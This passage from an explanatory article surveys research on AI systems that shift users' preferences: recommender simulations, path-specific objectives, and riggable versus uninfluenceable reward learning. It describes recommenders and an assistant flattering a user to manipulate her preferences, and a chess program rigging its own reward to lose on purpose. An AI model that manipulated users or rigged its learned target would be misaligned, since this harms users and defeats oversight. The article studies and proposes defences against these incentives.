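| Long horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by greatly shifting users' preferences. The content it showed them had zero net value according to their initial preferences and negative value according to their natural preferences. Planning only one step ahead reduced this effect but didn't prevent it.

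The penalised long-horizon recommender has the highest sum, but the team trained it to maximise that sum, so this result mainly confirms that the training worked. Its engagement is 30% lower than the unpenalised version's. Carroll and colleagues call this reduction slight, but a company that depends on engagement might consider it large.

These four recommenders trained on the simulated users themselves. A real developer would want to avoid experimenting on people and would have only the network to train on. The team therefore trained two more long-horizon recommenders on users that the network imagined, then tested them on the original simulated users. The penalised one scored 15.52 and the unpenalised one 3.36, so the penalty still worked when training relied on the network's estimates.

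### Cutting the path through preferences

A penalty doesn't remove the incentive to change people, and a large enough gain in engagement can outweigh the penalty. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose removing the incentive instead. They call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify what it should be like and deliberate influence can easily harm it. People's preferences and political beliefs are examples.

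Suppose a user asks the assistant for feedback on her business plan this week and again next week. She scores each reply as follows:

| | Plain reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| While she wants plain feedback | 6 | 4 |
| Once she wants praise | 0 | 10 |

She starts out wanting plain feedback, but a flattering reply this week will make her want praise next week. Two plain replies score 6 + 6 = 12, while two flattering ones score 4 + 10 = 14. Ordinary training therefore favours flattery, even though she dislikes it at first.

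A *path-specific objective* scores each reply as if it had no effect on her preferences. The developer chooses a default reply, ā, and works out what her preferences would be after it, Z_ā. If π is the policy that will choose the later replies, the score of reply a is, up to a constant,

$$U(a,\ \pi,\ Z_{\bar a})$$

With the plain reply as the default, her preferences next week are fixed at wanting plain feedback. A flattering reply this week then earns 4 + 6 = 10, compared with 12 for a plain one, so the assistant gives plain feedback and has no reason to change her preferences. It still adapts if something else changes them. If a friend's encouragement makes her want praise by next week, the assistant will see this and flatter her.

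In a causal diagram, an arrow runs from each variable to whatever it directly affects. A policy can have an *instrumental control incentive* over a person's preferences only if a path of arrows leads from its action, through those preferences, to its reward. The path-specific objective removes the arrows into the person's preferences, so no such path remains.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated agent that wants ice cream. A long path earns 1 point because the ice cream melts on the way. A short path earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push him into a river. Ordinary training leads the agent to push him. When the designer treats the person's position as delicate, the agent takes the long path, though it would take the short one if he fell in by accident.

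The score depends on a combination that never occurs, which in the example is a user who has received the flattering reply with the preferences she would have had after the plain one. Farquhar and colleagues point out that no experiment can identify the score, except for effects one step ahead. A randomised baseline group shows what people want after plain replies, but nobody in it has received the flattery. Developers can calculate the score in a simulation, or estimate it with further assumptions.

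### Change as a side effect

An assistant with no incentive to change her preferences may still change them. Suppose this week's flattering reply also contains better advice, so she scores it 7 instead of 4. Its score under the path-specific objective is then 7 + 6 = 13, which is more than 12, so the assistant flatters her and changes her preferences as a side effect. Next week the assistant takes her new preferences as given and flatters her again. She receives the same replies as she would have under ordinary training.

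Carroll and colleagues' penalty counts side effects, but it may not be large enough to prevent them. Summed over her current, initial and natural preferences, two flattering replies score 17 + 11 + 11 = 39, and two plain ones score 36.

Farquhar and colleagues saw side effects in their own simulation, which had ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever they saw. Every ten steps, the simulation replaced the recommenders that had the worst path-specific scores with copies of those that had the best. Selecting by this score slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they showed people the same topics repeatedly.

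Path-specific objectives are therefore safe only if preferences are *stable*, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since they already withstand pressure from many sides, but know of no way to prove that something is stable.

*Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) describes another way side effects can arise. In its example, a mobile game matches a new player with a stronger opponent who carries an expensive sword, so that she will lose, attribute the loss to the sword and buy one. To remove the incentive to change her opinion of the swords, the game could choose opponents by predicting what she would buy if that opinion stayed the same. But a match also teaches her about the game. If the opponents who teach her the most also make her overrate the sword, choosing opponents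 for what they teach will still lead her to overrate it. In a reply, one of the researchers behind the remedy agreed that removing the incentive doesn't make people's opinions safe from influence.

### A target that the system can't move

Path-specific objectives assume that the developer can already score replies. When a system has to learn what to aim for, it may also be able to influence what it learns. Suppose the assistant gives the user one reply, asks which style she wants, and takes her answer as its target from then on. She asks for plain feedback after a plain reply and for praise after a flattering one. Praise scores 10 with a user who wants praise, and plain feedback scores 6 with a user who wants plain feedback, so the assistant scores highest if it flatters her before it asks.

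Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, call such a process *riggable*. Let h be a complete history of actions and observations, and P(R | h) the probability that the process settles on reward function R after that history. The process is *unriggable* if, from any point h_m onwards, the expected target is the same whatever the system does:

$$\sum_h P(h\mid h_m,\pi)\sum_R P(R\mid h)\,R\quad\text{is the same for every policy }\pi$$

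The assistant fails this test because its first reply determines the target.

Even an unriggable process can go wrong. For example, a coin toss might decide whether a chess program plays white or black. Before the toss, the program can reverse the rewards, so that it earns a point when its opponent wins. Either way, there is a 50% chance that its goal will be for white to win, so the process is unriggable. But the program will reverse the rewards, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

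Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stricter condition. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the target depends only on the environment μ, meaning facts that the system's actions can't change, and the history matters only as evidence about those facts:

$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

Any learning process can meet this condition if the developer redefines the target as what the process would have produced under a fixed default policy. The paper compares this to telling a system to maximise whatever reward people would have written in an envelope if they had never switched it on. The system can write its own note, but that won't change what people would have written. For the assistant, the target could be the style the user would have asked for after a plain reply. Flattering her first wouldn't change that target, and would only make her request useless as evidence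 of it, because she would then ask for praise whatever she would have asked for otherwise.

They tested the idea with a simulated child who must ask a parent whether to become a banker, worth 10 points, or a doctor, worth 1. Each move subtracts 0.1 points, and the father is closer than the mother. The standard child gives the two careers equal weight until it asks, then adopts the first answer it hears. The counterfactual child aims for the career the mother would name, whether or not it asks her.

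| What the parents would say | Standard child, by its own target | Standard child, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first row, the standard child already knows what its mother will say, but wastes moves asking her because only hearing the answer sets its target. In the second row, it avoids asking because either answer would commit it to the less rewarding career. An assistant that learned from users' answers could have a similar reason not to ask for criticism.

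Armstrong and colleagues note that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. A developer who keeps the power to correct a badly chosen target therefore gives up the guarantee that the condition provides.

Fixing the target also doesn't protect the user. In the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues, Derek's assistant couldn't alter its target, but it still turned him into an unhappy poet.

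### Choosing a baseline

All these methods require the developer to specify how preferences would have changed without the system. Farquhar and colleagues list three ways to do this: simulate how preferences would evolve under a trusted policy, assume a rule for how they normally drift, or treat them as fixed. They consider simulating a trusted policy the most principled option. Treating preferences as fixed is the easiest, but it can lock in a bad starting point, and Farquhar and colleagues recommend it only when preferences would change little anyway.

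A trusted policy is hard to find when nearly everyone uses AI. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that earlier recommenders may have pushed users to extremes before the developer starts measuring. In an appendix, they estimate users' initial preferences from their later choices and simulate a different history from that starting point. These estimates were somewhat less accurate than the forecasts, and they reach back only to each user's first recorded interaction. Someone who grew up with chatbots may never have had adult preferences free of their influence.

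A baseline that removes only one product can also hide that product's effect if similar products remain. Suppose people would want a praise level of 3 if no assistants existed, and come to want 7 after using any of three rival products. If one of them disappeared, its users would switch to another and still want 7. Each assistant would therefore appear to have no effect, although together they have raised the level everyone wants by 4 points. A baseline in which users get a plain-spoken assistant instead would reveal the effect, but only if they didn't also use the rivals.

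Natural drift also includes manipulation. Without the assistant, a user would still meet advertisers, politicians and persuasive friends. Random recommendations don't remove this influence, because they reflect whatever people have put in the catalogue. If 60% of the videos about diets promote a useless supplement, so will about 60% of the random recommendations on diets. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, random recommendations moved people towards 80° even though the content was evenly mixed.

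The best defence of the baseline is that it only has to stop the system from gaining by its own influence. The baseline preferences don't have to be good, and other people's manipulation is a separate problem. This defence is reasonable for a recommender that would otherwise push people to extremes. It is less convincing for an assistant that could help someone resist a scam, because the preferences that person would have after being deceived would count as natural.

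### Changes that people welcome

Ashton and Franklin (2022) object in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that these methods treat welcome and unwelcome changes alike. One of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them. If a recommender gave him a taste for them, he would welcome the change, but Carroll and colleagues' penalty would still count against it.

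A comment on Armstrong and Gorman's post illustrates a possible drawback of this approach. A website shows up to five posts in a row, and a visitor leaves as soon as she declines one. She clicks on a post about cats 50% of the time. She clicks on a first post about pandas only 40% of the time, but if she does, she becomes interested in pandas and clicks on the rest. Showing pandas yields 2 clicks on average, and showing cats about 0.97. A recommender that ignores its effect on her interests predicts only 0.66 clicks from pandas, so it shows her cats. That is the right result if the panda posts are addictive nonsense, but not if she would have been glad to learn about pandas.

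Carroll and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They treat natural drift as one item on an incomplete list of changes that a developer considers safe, and a large distance from it as a reason to investigate. A developer could add other changes, such as a growing interest in harder books. But their training objective applies the penalty before anyone investigates.

Ashton and Franklin want systems to learn people's *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about their own preferences and how those change. A recommender could explain how a series of videos is likely to affect a user's tastes and ask for consent, much as film ratings warn viewers. They argue that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but admit that a recommender could try to change them too. Asking people before they start using the system would reduce that risk, but it wouldn't work for people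 who can't judge a taste until they have acquired it.

### When the estimate is wrong

If the model of what people would have wanted is wrong, training will anchor the system to preferences that nobody would have had. Carroll and colleagues can compare the network's predictions of choices with what users chose, and in their simulation this check revealed when the choice formula was wrong. But different preferences can lead to the same choices, so the network's predictions can be accurate even when its estimates of preferences are wrong.

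Among the recommenders that trained on imagined users, the network estimated the penalised one's sum at 15.15, close to the true 15.52, but the unpenalised one's at 7.17, more than twice the true 3.36. It estimated the unpenalised recommender's natural-drift score at 1.48, when the true value was −1.83. It still ranked the penalised recommender higher, but a developer who approved any recommender with a positive estimate for that score would have approved both. Developers most need accurate estimates for the recommenders that move users furthest, but the network was least accurate about those, presumably because they took users furthest from the histories it had learned from.

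### Applying the idea to language models

A brief search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no application of these three methods to language models. Some recent papers use similar causal tools for other purposes. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) proposes a method to stop a reward model from rewarding irrelevant features such as an answer's length. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) examines how people who care most about helpfulness would have judged prompts that the dataset gave to people with a different objective. These papers vary the answer and the prompt respectively, but neither examines what the same people would have wanted if they had never used the system.

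A random recommender has no obvious counterpart for an assistant, because the recommender chooses among things that people made, whereas a language model that picked words at random would write nonsense. The baseline would have to be another assistant, such as an older, blunter version.

A developer with a randomised baseline group could try a simple version of this anchoring without simulating anyone, by having that group judge the new assistant's answers and training the reward model only on their judgments. In the three-month trial described earlier, 68% of the new assistant's users preferred the flattering answer, compared with 56% of the baseline group. Training only on the baseline group's judgments would give a reward gap in favour of flattery of 0.24 instead of 0.75. With a KL penalty of β = 0.5 and a reference policy that flatters half the time, the best policy would flatter 62%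 of the time instead of 82%.

This comes close to uninfluenceable learning, because the assistant has no long relationship with the people who set its target. The developer would still have to give those people any missing facts. Their judgments also show only what people like the user would want on average, so the developer wouldn't know whether she would have wanted 0, 3 or 8.
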